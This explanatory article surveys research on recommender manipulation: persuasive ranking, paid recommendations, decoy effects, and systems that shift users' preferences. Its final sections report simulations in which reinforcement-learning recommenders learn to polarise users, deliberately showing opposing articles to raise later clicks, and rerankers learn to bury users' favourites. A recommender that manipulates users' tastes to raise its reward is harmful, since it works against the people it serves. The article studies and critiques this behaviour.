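The platform may gain from stocking a product that is worse than B for everyone. Suppose it adds a product D, which users know is worth 0.4 and which earns a slightly lower commission than B. A searcher who sees D first will go on to look at A if A's chance of fitting is at least 44%, compared with 53% for a searcher who sees B first. When the prior is low and the difference in commission is small, the platform therefore shows D first instead of B.

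### Who gains from a visible rule

The table below shows the average value each type of user gets after search costs. It also includes an arrangement in which the platform sends a recommendation separately from the ranking.

| Prior | Arrangement | Normalised profit | Captive | Searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Hidden rule, A always first | 0.425 | 0.250 | 0.431 |
| 0.25 | Visible ranking rule | 0.696 | 0.393 | 0.474 |
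| 0.25 | Visible ranking rule and separate recommendation | 0.782 | 0.250 | 0.431 |
| 0.10 | Hidden rule, A always first | 0.350 | 0.100 | 0.383 |
| 0.10 | Visible ranking rule | 0.388 | 0.094 | 0.378 |
| 0.10 | Visible ranking rule and separate recommendation | 0.493 | 0.100 | 0.383 |

At a prior of 0.25, a visible ranking rule benefits everyone. All of the users' gain comes from the 29% who see B first because A doesn't fit them. The captives among them get a product worth 0.5 instead of one worth nothing, and the searchers no longer have to look for it.

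At a prior of 0.10, the platform gains and both types of user lose a little. Captives always lose from negative sorting, but searchers can gain from it if the reviews are uninformative enough, because the order then gives them information they can't easily get otherwise. In this example, they would gain if the reviews were conclusive less than about 41% of the time.

Suppose the platform can also attach a label such as "recommended for you" to either product, and users understand how it chooses the label. The platform no longer has to use the order to convey information, so it always puts A first, to steer as many people as possible, and uses the label to persuade. At a prior of 0.25, it recommends A in the same cases where it used to put A first. But when it recommends B, A is still on top, so captives buy A anyway and searchers have to spend effort to reach B.

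Users lose what they gained from transparency, and the platform's profit rises again. At a prior of 0.10, the label removes the harm done by a visible ranking rule but leaves users no better off than with a hidden rule. Boleslavsky and colleagues suggest requiring platforms to make any product they recommend easy to inspect and buy, so that they can't recommend one thing and push another. European law on ranking disclosures doesn't require this consistency.

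The model makes the strong assumption that users know the rule and correctly work out the probabilities from it. Even so, it is a useful counterexample to the idea that explaining an algorithm must help its users.

### When sellers pay for the recommendation

The platform in that model can profit from captive users who never look further. *Optimal Recommender System Design* (Lee, 2021) studies a platform that has only information to sell. Users can reach every product freely, so sellers will pay for a recommendation only if users have a reason to follow it.

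In an example from *Optimal Recommendation Mechanisms* (Lee, 2026), a customer is looking for bug spray. There are two sprays, and each is probably wrong for him, so without advice he buys neither. The platform knows which sprays suit him, and each seller knows its own profit margin, which lies between 0 and 1. If the platform auctions the recommendation to the highest bidder, the customer learns only that one seller outbid the other, so he ignores the recommendation. The sellers expect this and pay nothing. Lee proves that a standard auction of this kind brings in no revenue.

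To earn anything, the platform has to favour sprays that suit the customer, which it can do by giving their sellers a discount and charging the others extra. Suppose each spray suits 30% of customers and every margin is equally likely. The platform then needs to treat a seller's margin as about 0.17 higher if its spray suits the customer and 0.17 lower if it doesn't. With this adjustment, a recommended spray suits him half the time, so he breaks even on average and is just willing to buy it. A larger adjustment would give him better advice but earn the platform less, so the platform doesn't go further.

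The general rule gives each product a score and recommends the one with the highest, or none if every score is negative. When buying nothing is an attractive alternative, the score is:

score = (revenue the platform can expect from the seller) − λ × (value of buying nothing − value of the product to the user)

Lee calls the second term the cost of persuasion. It lowers the score of products that don't suit the user and raises the score of those that do. The number λ measures how much revenue the platform gives up to keep its recommendations credible, and it is zero if users would follow them anyway. A user's protection comes largely from being able to leave without buying. If she would rather have any of the products than none, the platform can give much more weight to what sellers pay.

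Lee finds that restricting the platform's access to data on which products suit users makes its recommendations less informative and harms users with poor alternatives.

### When users can check for themselves

Users who doubt a recommendation can look for reviews elsewhere, if they have time. Gao and Ma (2026), in *Recommendations with Costly Verification*, ask whether making such checks easier leads to more honest recommendations. In their model, a platform earns more from a risky product than from a safe one. The platform recommends the risky product whenever that product is good and sometimes when it is bad. Users can check whether the product is good, but checking is harder for some than for others. Only those who don't check will accept a bad product. As the platform recommends bad products more often, more users check, which limits how often it can recommend them.

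Making checking easier often helps users. In one example, reducing the effort of checking by about a sixth for everyone lowers false recommendations from 14.8% to 13.3% of all products. But easier checking can also leave users worse off. In another example, half of all products are bad, and 70% of users can check easily, while checking takes the other 30% 20 times as much effort on average. At first, the platform keeps its standards fairly high so that the 70% will trust it without checking. Once checking becomes easy enough, most of them will check whatever the platform does, so it no longer gains by trying to keep their trust and exploits the other 30% instead. False recommendations then jump from 19% to 46% of all products, and users' average welfare falls by 6%.

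Gao and Ma prove that making recommendations easier to check can increase false recommendations or leave users worse off on average only if the platform commits to its policy in advance. Without that commitment, the platform keeps adding bad products until recommending one more earns no more than offering the safe product. It reaches that point sooner when fewer people accept recommendations unchecked.

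But however hard it is to check, users do at least as well when the platform can commit, provided that the platform earns something from the safe product and the risky one is worth taking on average. A platform that commits takes into account how each false recommendation damages trust in its other recommendations, so it makes fewer false ones. How easier checking affects honesty therefore depends on which users are close to deciding to check, which a regulator may find hard to measure.

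### Steering by asking questions

A chatbot may ask what the user wants before it recommends anything. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) models an assistant that narrows down a set of items by asking questions. Each question divides the remaining items into groups. The user senses the average value to her of each group, but not of each item in it, and picks the group with the highest average. This continues until she picks a group with only one item. The assistant has information about how much each item is worth to the platform, but none about the user's tastes.

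Suppose a user is choosing among four restaurants, worth 4, 9, 1 and 0 to her, and the platform most wants her to choose the one worth 4. The assistant asks whether she would like that one or something else. The other three are worth 3.3 on average, so she takes the one offered and never finds out about the one worth 9.

The assistant can only lead her to an item worth at least the average of the whole set, which here means the restaurant worth 4 or the one worth 9. If it knew her tastes, it could lead her to the platform's favourite of these items with a single question. Because it doesn't, any fixed order of questions will fail badly for some tastes.

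The best policy proposes one item after another, choosing the first at random and giving more profitable items a better chance. With n items, it guarantees the platform at least 1/(n − 1) of what an all-knowing assistant would earn, which is a third for four restaurants. Asking other kinds of questions, such as about cuisine or price, would not improve this guarantee.

In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio argues that this is a problem for calls for full transparency, because a completely predictable algorithm is fragile. But in the model, this fragility hurts the platform. And the user responds only to the average values, so publishing the probabilities behind the random choice wouldn't change what she does.

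Banchio and colleagues also show that the user never regrets an answer, in the sense that the next question always offers something at least as good as the groups she turned down, judged by their averages. This holds for the user in the example, even though she missed a restaurant worth more than twice as much to her as what she got. A recommender could therefore pass a test based on regret and still serve its users poorly.

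So far the assistant has had to include every item in some group. If it can hide items from a user who doesn't know about them and won't leave, it shows her the platform's favourite. Being able to leave protects her, as in Lee's model. If she has an alternative elsewhere and the assistant doesn't know how good it is, the best policy gives every item some chance of appearing, because hiding the one she wants might drive her away.

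### Is persuading a rational user manipulation?

One answer is that choosing what to show first isn't manipulation. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and considers people who understand how that information came about and respond to it rationally. Such a user knows the rule that determines what she sees, is told nothing false and draws the right conclusion. Free information can't make her worse off on average, since she could always ignore it. The judge is right as often as she would have been without the prosecutor, and the customer looking for bug spray is neither better nor worse off on average.

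There can also be unselfish reasons to over-recommend an item. In *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, Che and Hörner study a recommender designed to help users learn from one another about a new product. The best design recommends the product to some early users more favourably than the evidence warrants, because otherwise too few people would try it.

The mathematics of the prosecutor and judge can apply even when nobody intends to persuade. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) shows that it also describes a recommender built to serve users well but working from noisy data. If 30% of users have a minority taste, errors in measuring taste can lead the recommender to show minority content to as many as 60% of users.

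The other answer is that a person can be rational and well informed about the rule and still be a victim of manipulation. Kamenica and Gentzkow ask whether the sender can gain when the receiver knows that he chose the information with "the intent of manipulating her action". The prosecutor could have run an investigation that made the judge right every time, but he designed one that left her right 70% of the time. Out of every 100 defendants, she therefore convicted 30 innocent people who would otherwise have gone free. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Inflated Recommendations*, find that a firm may do best by giving consumers limited information, so that some buy a product worth less to them than it costs to supply. If those buyers had known what the firm knew, they would have refused to pay a price that covered the cost.

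The two answers compare the user's position with different baselines. She is no worse off than she would be with no information, but she may be much worse off than she would be with everything the platform knew. The first baseline seems too lenient for a service that people use because they expect its help, but the second seems too strict, since any adviser who left out something useful would fail to meet it.

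The case for calling a display manipulative is stronger when it steers users as well as informing them. Under negative sorting, captives fully understand the rule and still do worse than they would if the platform put A first for everyone. Even if they ignore what the order implies about A, it still affects which product is easy to buy. The argument that free information can't hurt a rational user therefore doesn't apply to them, and it applies even less to users who misjudge what they see.

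## How can the mix of options exploit the way people judge?

People often judge an item partly by the items shown with it. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) gives the example of a $5 object, which seems cheap next to an $11 one and expensive next to a $1 one. Researchers call this a context effect. It lets a service change what someone picks by changing the other items it recommends, even if the person learns nothing new about the item they pick.

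Most of the research concerns two context effects. In the decoy effect, also called the attraction effect, the service adds an item that is clearly worse than one existing option (the target) but not clearly worse than another (the competitor). More people then prefer the target to the competitor. In the compromise effect, the service adds an extreme option, which makes an existing option look like a sensible middle choice.

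### How a decoy breaks the proportional formula

Suppose a traveller is choosing among four ways to make a trip. The figures below come from an example by Zhu and colleagues, who rate time and price on scales where lower is better.

| Option | Time | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Train | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Bus | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Coach | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 |

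When she sees only one option, she goes by the total, so she is most likely to accept the flight. When she sees several, she compares them and tries to avoid regret. For each option, she adds up how much slower and how much more expensive it is than each of the others, and gives it no credit for the ways in which it is better:

regret(i) = sum over other options j of [max(time i − time j, 0) + max(price i − price j, 0)]

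An option's score is e^(−regret), and picking nothing has a fixed score of e^(−1). As in Luce's rule, the chance of each outcome is its score divided by the sum of the scores.

If she sees only the bus and the flight, the bus has a regret of 0.7, because it is that much slower, and the flight has a regret of 0.6, because it is that much more expensive. Adding the coach doesn't change the bus's regret, because the bus is both faster and cheaper than the coach. But the flight is now more expensive than two alternatives, so its regret rises to 1.0.

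| Options shown | Flight | Train | Bus | Coach | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight and bus | 39% | – | 35% | – | 26% |
| Flight, bus and coach | 24% | – | 33% | 18% | 24% |
| Flight and train | 41% | 39% | – | – | 20% |
| Flight, train and bus | 25% | 32% | 21% | – | 22% |

The coach is a decoy for the bus, and adding it makes the bus overtake the flight. This breaks Luce's rule, under which the ratio between the flight's share and the bus's share could not change. If the coach took 18% of the choices and 24% chose nothing, the rule would leave 30% for the flight and 27% for the bus.

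The last two rows show a compromise effect. The traveller slightly prefers the flight to the train until the bus appears. The train then becomes the middle option on both time and price, and she is more likely to choose it than the flight or the bus.

The bus gains on the flight in this example, but its own share falls from 35% to 33%. In the classic decoy effect, the target's own share rises. Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2021) explain in *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options* that such a rise is a more serious problem for economic theory. It can't happen in any model where each person picks the item they value most and those values don't depend on what else is on the screen.

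Researchers disagree about why people choose this way. A decoy may make a hard choice easier to justify, because the target is clearly better than the decoy. It may also change how much weight people give to time or price. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) notes that theories about this weighting make opposite predictions. In one, people pay more attention to an attribute when the options differ widely on it, while in another, a wide range makes any given difference seem smaller.

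The two effects may also have different causes. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) studies a rule in which options gain from ranking well on each attribute. The rule can produce the decoy effect, because the decoy gives the target another option to outrank, but it can't produce the compromise effect.

### Do decoys work in real shops and recommenders?

Psychologists first reported the decoy effect in 1982, and many laboratory studies have found it since. In a typical study, people choose between products described by two numbers, such as a price and a quality rating. The effect is much harder to find when the products are more realistic. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports a series of studies with between 68 and 681 participants each, none of which found it. *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized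 Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024) reports that Yang and Lynn tried 91 choices and found a significant effect in 24% of those that used only numbers, but in just 4% of those that used pictures or verbal descriptions. The 4% rate is close to what chance alone would produce.

A flight search site should be a good place for decoys, because it describes flights by price and duration. Rafai and colleagues ran an experiment on one in 2019, with 146,851 searches by about 44,000 users. The site normally recommended the cheapest and the fastest flight at the top of the page. Some users also saw a third recommendation, a decoy for one of those two. For example, a decoy for the fastest flight cost at least as much and took at least as long as that flight, but was still faster than the cheapest one.

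The decoy made no detectable difference. About 17% of users selected a flight with or without it, and about 5% selected the cheapest or fastest one. When the site had a possible decoy for each flight and chose at random which decoy to show, users chose the target and the competitor equally often, about 2% of the time each.

The researchers then looked for an effect in 12 subgroups. They found one among searches made more than 28 days before departure, where 2.3% of users chose the target and 1.7% chose the competitor. If decoys had no effect, 12 independent tests would still produce at least one such result almost half the time. The experiment is strong evidence against a large effect on this site, but it was not an ideal test. The average search returned 38 flights, so some users may have noticed the decoy further down the page even when the site didn't recommend it. Airlines and departure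 times also differed, which made it harder to see that one flight was worse than another.

In a recommender, a decoy may even reduce demand for its target. Mousavi, Bockstedt and Adamopoulos (2021), in *Personalization and the Decoy Effect*, used a real film recommender and found that a decoy made personalised recommendations less effective. Their fuller study, *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems* (2023), found that a decoy increased demand for the target when everyone saw the same recommendations, but reduced it when the recommendations were personalised. They suggest that people expect a personalised list to be reliable, so an obviously poor item makes them doubt the system. If so, the decoy also gives users information about the recommender's quality, which works against the comparison it was meant to create.

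Two studies of real sales found effects, but both are hard to interpret. In *Profiting from the Decoy Effect*, Wu and Cosguner (2020) analysed sales at a large online diamond retailer, where a diamond sometimes costs no more than one that is smaller or otherwise worse. They estimated that shoppers noticed such a pair only 11% to 25% of the time, but that the better diamond sold faster when they did. The comparison may have informed shoppers rather than misled them, because a worse diamond at the same price is evidence that the better one is a bargain.

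Kato and colleagues tested decoy plans on a Japanese site where fans pay monthly subscriptions to artists and other creators. In their example, a creator who offers plans at 300 and 500 yen adds a decoy at 1,000 yen with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan. The researchers emailed 7,584 creators to suggest adding a decoy and did not email another 994. They report that decoys raised sales by about 5.7% for creators in the middle half of the sales range.

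The evidence for this figure is weak. Only 4.4% of the creators who got the email added a decoy, compared with 0.9% of the others. The underlying estimate is 5.75 on a logarithmic scale, which does not correspond to 5.7% and would mean that sales rose about 300-fold, which is not believable. The estimated gain also came from attracting more subscribers, whereas a decoy should mainly move people from the cheapest plan to the target plan.

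Decoys can affect how people judge information as well as what they buy. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) describes an earlier experiment by Eickhoff, in which people rated how relevant documents were to a search. They rated an irrelevant document as more relevant when it appeared with a clearly worse one.

The decoy effect is real in some simple choices, but there is little good evidence that it changes many people's choices in working recommenders. It may also do little harm when it does occur. Rafai and colleagues cite research that found decoys work best when the target and competitor are close in value, and someone who switches between two such options doesn't lose much.

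### Can a recommender learn to use decoys?

A human designer might never think of adding a decoy to a list of films. But a reranking model, which rates whole lists, could learn from the logs that some combinations bring more clicks than others. Zhu and colleagues built a simulation framework called Mirror to find out whether this happens. It has four stages:

1. A simulated user sees every item alone, before any recommendations. Her chance of clicking an item is its initial preference score, and the items with the highest scores are her favourites.
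2. Simple strategies show lists of items to the users and record what they click. Some lists follow the initial scores, while others aim for as many clicks as possible.
3. A recommender trains on these records and then makes its own recommendations to the same users.
4. The framework compares the resulting clicks with the initial scores.

The initial score is the chance that a user chooses an item, so it measures preference only indirectly. But it removes the influence of neighbouring items and earlier recommendations.

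The Manipulation Score compares a list with the same items ordered by their initial scores. C is the list's click rate, the average chance that the user clicks an item on it, and F is the share of her clicks that go to favourites. C₀ and F₀ are the same measures for the list ordered by initial scores.

Manipulation Score = exp( max{(F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F), 0} + max{(C − C₀)/(C₀ + C), 0} )

The score is 1 if the list neither increases clicks nor reduces the share of clicks that go to favourites. The highest possible score is e², or about 7.4.

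Suppose the traveller always looks at the first option on the screen, the second 80% of the time, and the third 60%. If the order is flight, bus, coach, she picks something 73% of the time, and 46% of her picks are the flight, her favourite. If the order is bus, coach, flight, she picks something 75% of the time, but only 22% of her picks are the flight. The second list has a Manipulation Score of about 1.46. Part of the change comes from the decoy and part from moving the flight to the bottom, and the score doesn't separate the two effects.

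The other measure, Preference Shift, is for users who see a series of recommendations. The framework ranks the user's favourites again after some rounds, once more by showing each item alone, and compares the new ranking with the original. Let o(d) be the share of items that the two rankings have in common among their first d places. Then:

Preference Shift = 1 − (1 − p) × [o(1) + p × o(2) + p² × o(3) + ...]

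The shift is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how much the lower places count. If p is 0.5, swapping the first and second favourites gives a shift of 0.5, while swapping the second and third gives 0.125.

### What happened in the four simulations

The first simulation used many variations on the flight, train, bus and coach. Zhu and colleagues compared DeepFM, which scores each item separately, with SetRank, a reranking model. When all the training data came from a strategy that used decoys, SetRank got more clicks than DeepFM, but a smaller share of those clicks went to the user's favourite.

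In the second simulation, the user was a model trained on records of real web searches. Each page showed five results, and the recommender could change only their order. The third and fourth simulations used series of recommendations. In the third, users had limited time, and their interest in ten topics changed with what they saw. In the fourth, a model trained on player data from NetEase Games chose among items for sale in a game.

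| Simulation | Recommender | Click rate | Clicks that went to favourites | Preference Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | Follows initial scores | 19.6% | 84% | – |
| | DeepFM | 20.1% | 75% | – |
| | SetRank | 20.3% | 73% | – |
| | Picks the order with most clicks | 23.2% | 55% | – |
| Topics | Follows initial interests | 36.3% | 67% | 0.002 |
| | Model that ignores recent clicks | 37.3% | 53% | 0.007 |
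| | Model that uses recent clicks | 38.3% | 32% | 0.014 |
| | Plans ahead for most clicks | 38.6% | 28% | 0.020 |
| Game items | Follows initial scores | 43.8% | 100% | 0.650 |
| | Model that ignores recent clicks (BERT4Rec) | 45.7% | 69% | 0.756 |
| | Model that uses recent clicks (BERT4Rec) | 49.5% | 61% | 0.769 |
| | Learns by trial and error to get most clicks | 55.2% | 57% | 0.774 |

In each simulation, the recommenders with the highest click rates had the lowest share of clicks on favourites. With the search results, the number of clicks on favourites also fell, from roughly 164 per 1,000 results shown under the initial order to 148 under SetRank and 128 under the order with the most clicks. Extra clicks on other items therefore can't fully explain the lower share.

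The order of results also seems to have affected clicks in the search simulation by changing how the simulated user rated them. She rated both her favourite result and a mediocre one higher if she saw the mediocre one first, and lower if she saw her favourite first. Training a model to get clicks can therefore reward it for putting worse results before the best one. When SetRank trained only on data from the click-maximising strategy, it put the user's favourite and least favourite results both in position 3.0 out of 5 on average, the same as a random order would. DeepFM put her favourite in position 2.6 and her least favourite in position 3.5.

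The training data made a large difference. Models that learned from click-maximising lists imitated them, and the more powerful models were more sensitive to the data. With clean data, SetRank served users' initial favourites better than the simpler models. On a real service, a harmful pattern could therefore pass from one model to the next through the logs, without anyone intending it.

Some of the results are weaker than they first appear. SetRank's click rate on the search results was only 0.2 percentage points higher than DeepFM's. A third model, LambdaFM, got fewer clicks than SetRank but had a higher Manipulation Score (1.15 against 1.14). The score adds its two parts together, so a model that predicts users' preferences poorly also gets a high score. A list also counts as manipulative if it brings more clicks while the share on favourites stays the same, although it may just be a better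 list. In the game, users' favourites changed a great deal even when the recommender followed their initial scores, and using recent clicks added only about 0.01 to the shift.

The main limitation is that all of these users were simulated. The users in the second and fourth simulations, whom Zhu and colleagues call "real users", were models trained to imitate people's clicks, and no real person saw the new lists. The simulations show that ordinary training can lead a recommender to exploit context effects if its users have them. Whether this happens on real services depends on how strong those effects are, and the flight experiment suggests they may be weak.

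### Products that seem better than they are

A decoy makes its target look better by comparison. Some products look better than they are even to people who have bought them, for example because their costs are hidden or delayed. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues call such products glossy in *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), and study a platform that can predict which products will be glossy to a particular user. A later version of the paper appeared in 2025 as *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*.

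The platform offers one product at a time and sets its price. A good product is worth 1 to the user and a bad one is worth 0. She can't see the quality, but she learns about it from experience. She eventually gets bad news if the product is bad, and never if it is good. Some bad products are glossy, which means the bad news can't arrive until the gloss wears off. She knows that glossy products exist and allows for them correctly when she updates her beliefs.

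Her one mistake is not realising that the platform knows, from data on similar customers, which products start out glossy. She therefore draws no conclusion from being offered one product instead of another.

For example, suppose half of all products are good, a quarter are bad and glossy, and a quarter are bad and plain. Suppose also that the gloss never wears off. The user thinks a new product has a 50% chance of being good, so she will pay up to 0.50 for it, which is what the platform charges. As time passes without bad news, she rules out the possibility that the product is bad and plain. Two thirds of the remaining products are good, so the price she will pay rises towards 0.67.

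Her reasoning would be right if the platform had chosen the product at random, but a platform that knows which products are glossy can offer her one of those. She then pays between 0.50 and 0.67 for something worth nothing, and she never gets the bad news that would make her stop. A plain product is less profitable for the platform, because a third of plain products are bad and she will eventually find out if hers is one of them.

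If the gloss wears off quickly, the same data helps her. Selling a glossy product is no longer worthwhile for the platform, because she will soon discover that it is bad. The platform instead offers a plain product, which has a two in three chance of being good, and she still pays only 0.50 for it at first.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that both outcomes occur in general. If gloss wears off fast enough, giving the platform this data raises both its profit and the user's welfare. If gloss lasts long enough, the platform's profit still rises, but the user's welfare falls by more. So one can't tell from the platform's profits whether the data is helping or harming users.

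When gloss is long-lasting, a larger catalogue can make the user worse off because it gives the platform more chances to find a product that will fool her. In the example, the chance that at least one product is glossy rises from 44% with two products to 94% with ten. The proof assumes that the platform already has enough products and that the user initially considers them all about equally promising. Otherwise, a glossy product might look too poor to be worth offering.

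This contradicts the usual view that more choice is good for consumers. It also can't happen in Viappiani and Boutilier's theory, where the system acts in the user's interest.

The results depend on the user's one mistake. A fully rational user could treat any offer other than the product she thought most promising as a sign of manipulation, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that the platform could not then use its extra data. They leave open whether people will learn to do this with experience of such platforms. The theorems cover only gloss that wears off fast enough or slowly enough, and the paper has no data on how long it lasts for real products.

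The user's tastes never change in this model. She wants a good product, and she would stop buying the glossy one if she learned what the platform knows. A recommender that changed her tastes would be harder to correct, because telling her the truth about the product might not change her mind.

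## Can a series of recommendations change what a user wants?

In theory, a series of recommendations can change what a user wants. If picking an item makes a user more likely to pick it again, a system that chooses her options today also influences what she will choose next month. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) studies how far a system can shift such a user's preferences and how hard the shift is to reverse.

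### A user who grows attached to what she picks

In their model, the same three steps repeat many times:

1. The system shows k of the n items in its catalogue.
2. The user picks one of them by Luce's rule, so each item's chance is in proportion to its score.
3. The pick enters her memory, which records the share of her past picks that went to each item. The scores then change to fit the new memory.

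Scores can depend on memory in many ways. For example, picking one item may make a similar item more attractive to the user and another less attractive. The system isn't given this relationship in advance. It earns something from each pick, such as advertising revenue, and the amount an item earns can change from round to round.

Suppose there are three items, the system shows two at a time, and an item's score is 0.2 plus 0.8 times its share of the user's past picks. The 0.2 gives even an item the user has never picked some chance. If the past shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the scores are 0.84, 0.28 and 0.28.

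| Menu | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 2 | 75% | 25% | not shown |
| Items 1 and 3 | 75% | not shown | 25% |
| Items 2 and 3 | not shown | 50% | 50% |

The system can also produce any mixture of the three rows by choosing among these menus at random. If it shows items 2 and 3 five-ninths of the time, and each of the other two menus two-ninths of the time, she is equally likely to pick any of the three items next, despite her strong habit. But no mixture gives item 1 more than a 75% chance of being picked, or item 2 more than a 50% chance.

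Agarwal and Brown call the patterns of choice that a system can produce from a given memory "instantaneously realizable". Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, give a quick test for them. A pattern is available if every item i satisfies:

(target share of i) / (score of i) ≤ (1/k) × sum over all items j of (target share of j) / (score of j)

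An item with a low score needs more time on the screen to reach a given share. The test checks that no item would need more time than is available.

Her present pattern of 80%, 10% and 10% fails the test, because item 1 gives 0.95 on the left and only 0.83 on the right. The system can't keep her habit as strong as it is. If it always shows item 1 and alternates items 2 and 3 beside it, item 1's share of her picks gradually falls to about 71% and stays there. This happens because each time she picks the other item, her preference for it grows.

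The system therefore can't lead a user to some tastes, and how many depends on the floor, which is the score an item gets even if the user has never chosen it. If the score were 0.02 plus 0.98 times the item's share of past choices, the system could keep item 1 at about 96% of the user's choices. It is harder to narrow the choices of a user who often tries things regardless of habit.

### Why some early menus cannot be undone

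Suppose the system shows only items 1 and 2 for the first 100 rounds, and the user splits her picks evenly. Item 3 then has a score of 0.2, against 0.6 for each of the other two, so the chance that she picks it when it first appears is only 25%. Even if the system shows item 3 in every round from then on, its share of her past picks takes about 380 more rounds to reach a third.

This history also limits which patterns the system can produce regardless of what has happened before. Agarwal and Brown call a pattern "everywhere" realizable if the system can produce it from any memory. This example has no such pattern. Any of the three items could be the neglected one, so the pattern would have to give each item at most 25%, and the shares would total at most 75% instead of the required 100%. With a floor of one third (and a score of 1/3 plus 2/3 times the past share), only the even split qualifies.

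The floor can be lower when the catalogue is large. If the highest possible score is 1, a floor of k/n is enough to make the even split available from any memory. For a screen of ten items from a catalogue of a thousand, that floor is 0.01. With a somewhat higher floor, the system can come close to any pattern that spreads her picks widely enough.

Long histories are slow to reverse because every past pick counts equally. If 80 of a user's first 100 picks went to item 1, she would have to make 700 more picks, none of them item 1, to bring its share down to 10%. Bringing it back up to 80% would then take another 2,800 picks, all of item 1. Each swing multiplies the length of the history, so even a system that could dictate every pick would have time for only a few swings.

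Agarwal and Brown use this slowness to prove that some early menus commit the system permanently. In one of their cases, items a and b bring in money for the first two thirds of the period, after which item c might start to bring in far more. A system that shows a and b early on earns the most it can at that stage, but leaves the user with no history of picking c. Showing b and c from the start would have earned half as much at first but made picking c a habit. To catch up, c needs about as many picks as b already has. The user would have to pick c in every remaining round, which won't happen.

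No algorithm does well in both possible futures, even with an exact model of how the user's tastes adapt, because it must choose the early menus before the later rewards are revealed. Its total shortfall against the best fixed way of choosing menus can therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Agarwal and Brown give an algorithm whose average shortfall shrinks towards zero if the comparison covers only varied patterns of choice that can be reached whatever the user has picked before. It begins by showing the items the user has picked least, to even out the user's history and estimate how their tastes respond. Agarwal and Brown take this as an argument for variety that should appeal even to a platform interested only in revenue, because a user deep in a "rabbit hole" is hard to draw back when circumstances change.

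In their later paper, old picks gradually count for less. If each pick loses 1% of its weight whenever she makes another, bringing item 1 down from 80% to 10% takes at most about 207 picks, however long her history is. This makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also gives the system more power over her. If her liking for an item grows roughly in line with her familiarity with it and the floor is low, the system can earn nearly as much revenue as it would from almost any pattern of picks it wanted.

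### What a system gains from changing tastes

So far the user has always picked something. Suppose she can also close the app, and that this option has a score of 0.5. Her history then also affects how often she picks an item. If her past picks are spread evenly across all the items, any two have a combined score of 0.93, and she picks one of them 65% of the time. If her past picks are split between items 1 and 2 only, those two have a combined score of 1.2, and she picks one of them 71% of the time. She is most likely to pick something when all the items she habitually chooses fit on one screen.

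A recommender can change what a user wants without being designed to. If it always shows the two highest-scoring items out of three, the third never appears, and the user's history narrows to the other two. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a recommender that treats users' tastes as fixed when they actually drift towards whatever it recommends. The more such a system favours items it already expects to do well, the more it can polarise its users.

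A system that maximises engagement over a long period has a further incentive to change users' tastes. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) analyses recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward is usually engagement, such as clicks. The system receives only a record of recent behaviour, which omits important information.

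They give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob's friends appear in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to read an article about federal politics. A diagram of causes and effects therefore needs a separate place for the user's interests, which the system can't observe. The diagram then contains this path:

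recommendation → user's later interests → user's later clicks → reward

*Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this kind of connection an instrumental control incentive. A system has this incentive if it could use its decision to control something in order to get reward. In a diagram, the incentive is possible if that thing lies on a path from the decision to the reward. Designers can try to remove the path, for example by rewarding the system for the clicks that a user's original opinions would predict.

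Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender system has an instrumental goal of changing a user's interests only if it can influence those interests and doing so would raise its expected reward. When both conditions hold, they call the behaviour "learnable". They built a simulation to see whether a system would learn it.

In the simulation, the system makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five types of user. The "strong left" user, for example, begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

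The system learned to first test the user's reactions. With left-wing users, it then spent much of the second quarter of the session recommending right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, before returning to left-wing ones. It used the same kind of strategy on every type of user except the centrist.

A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles, each with a 40% chance of being clicked, bring 12 clicks on average. Suppose the system instead starts with eight right-wing articles, each with a 10% chance, and these are enough to raise the chance of a click on later recommendations to 75%. The first eight bring only 0.8 clicks, but the remaining 22 bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3. A system that maximised only the chance of the next click would never give up a 40% chance for a 10% one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan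 and colleagues, 2023) points out that optimising over a longer period gives a system more opportunities to manipulate, since no recommender can get someone addicted in a single step.

### Having an incentive and acting on it

A system with an incentive to change a user's tastes may fail to act on it because it has too little data or training, or because its model is too simple to find the strategy. A system may also change tastes by accident. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentive, which concerns what the best policies would gain from control, from intention, which concerns the system's reasons for choosing its policy.

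Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a test for whether a recommender system exploits its influence on users' interests. They compare the policy the system learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later interests. If the two ever recommend different things, the system is exploiting its influence. The test doesn't require knowing why the system made its recommendations, but the hypothetical training, though possible in a simulation, is hard to carry out for a real service.

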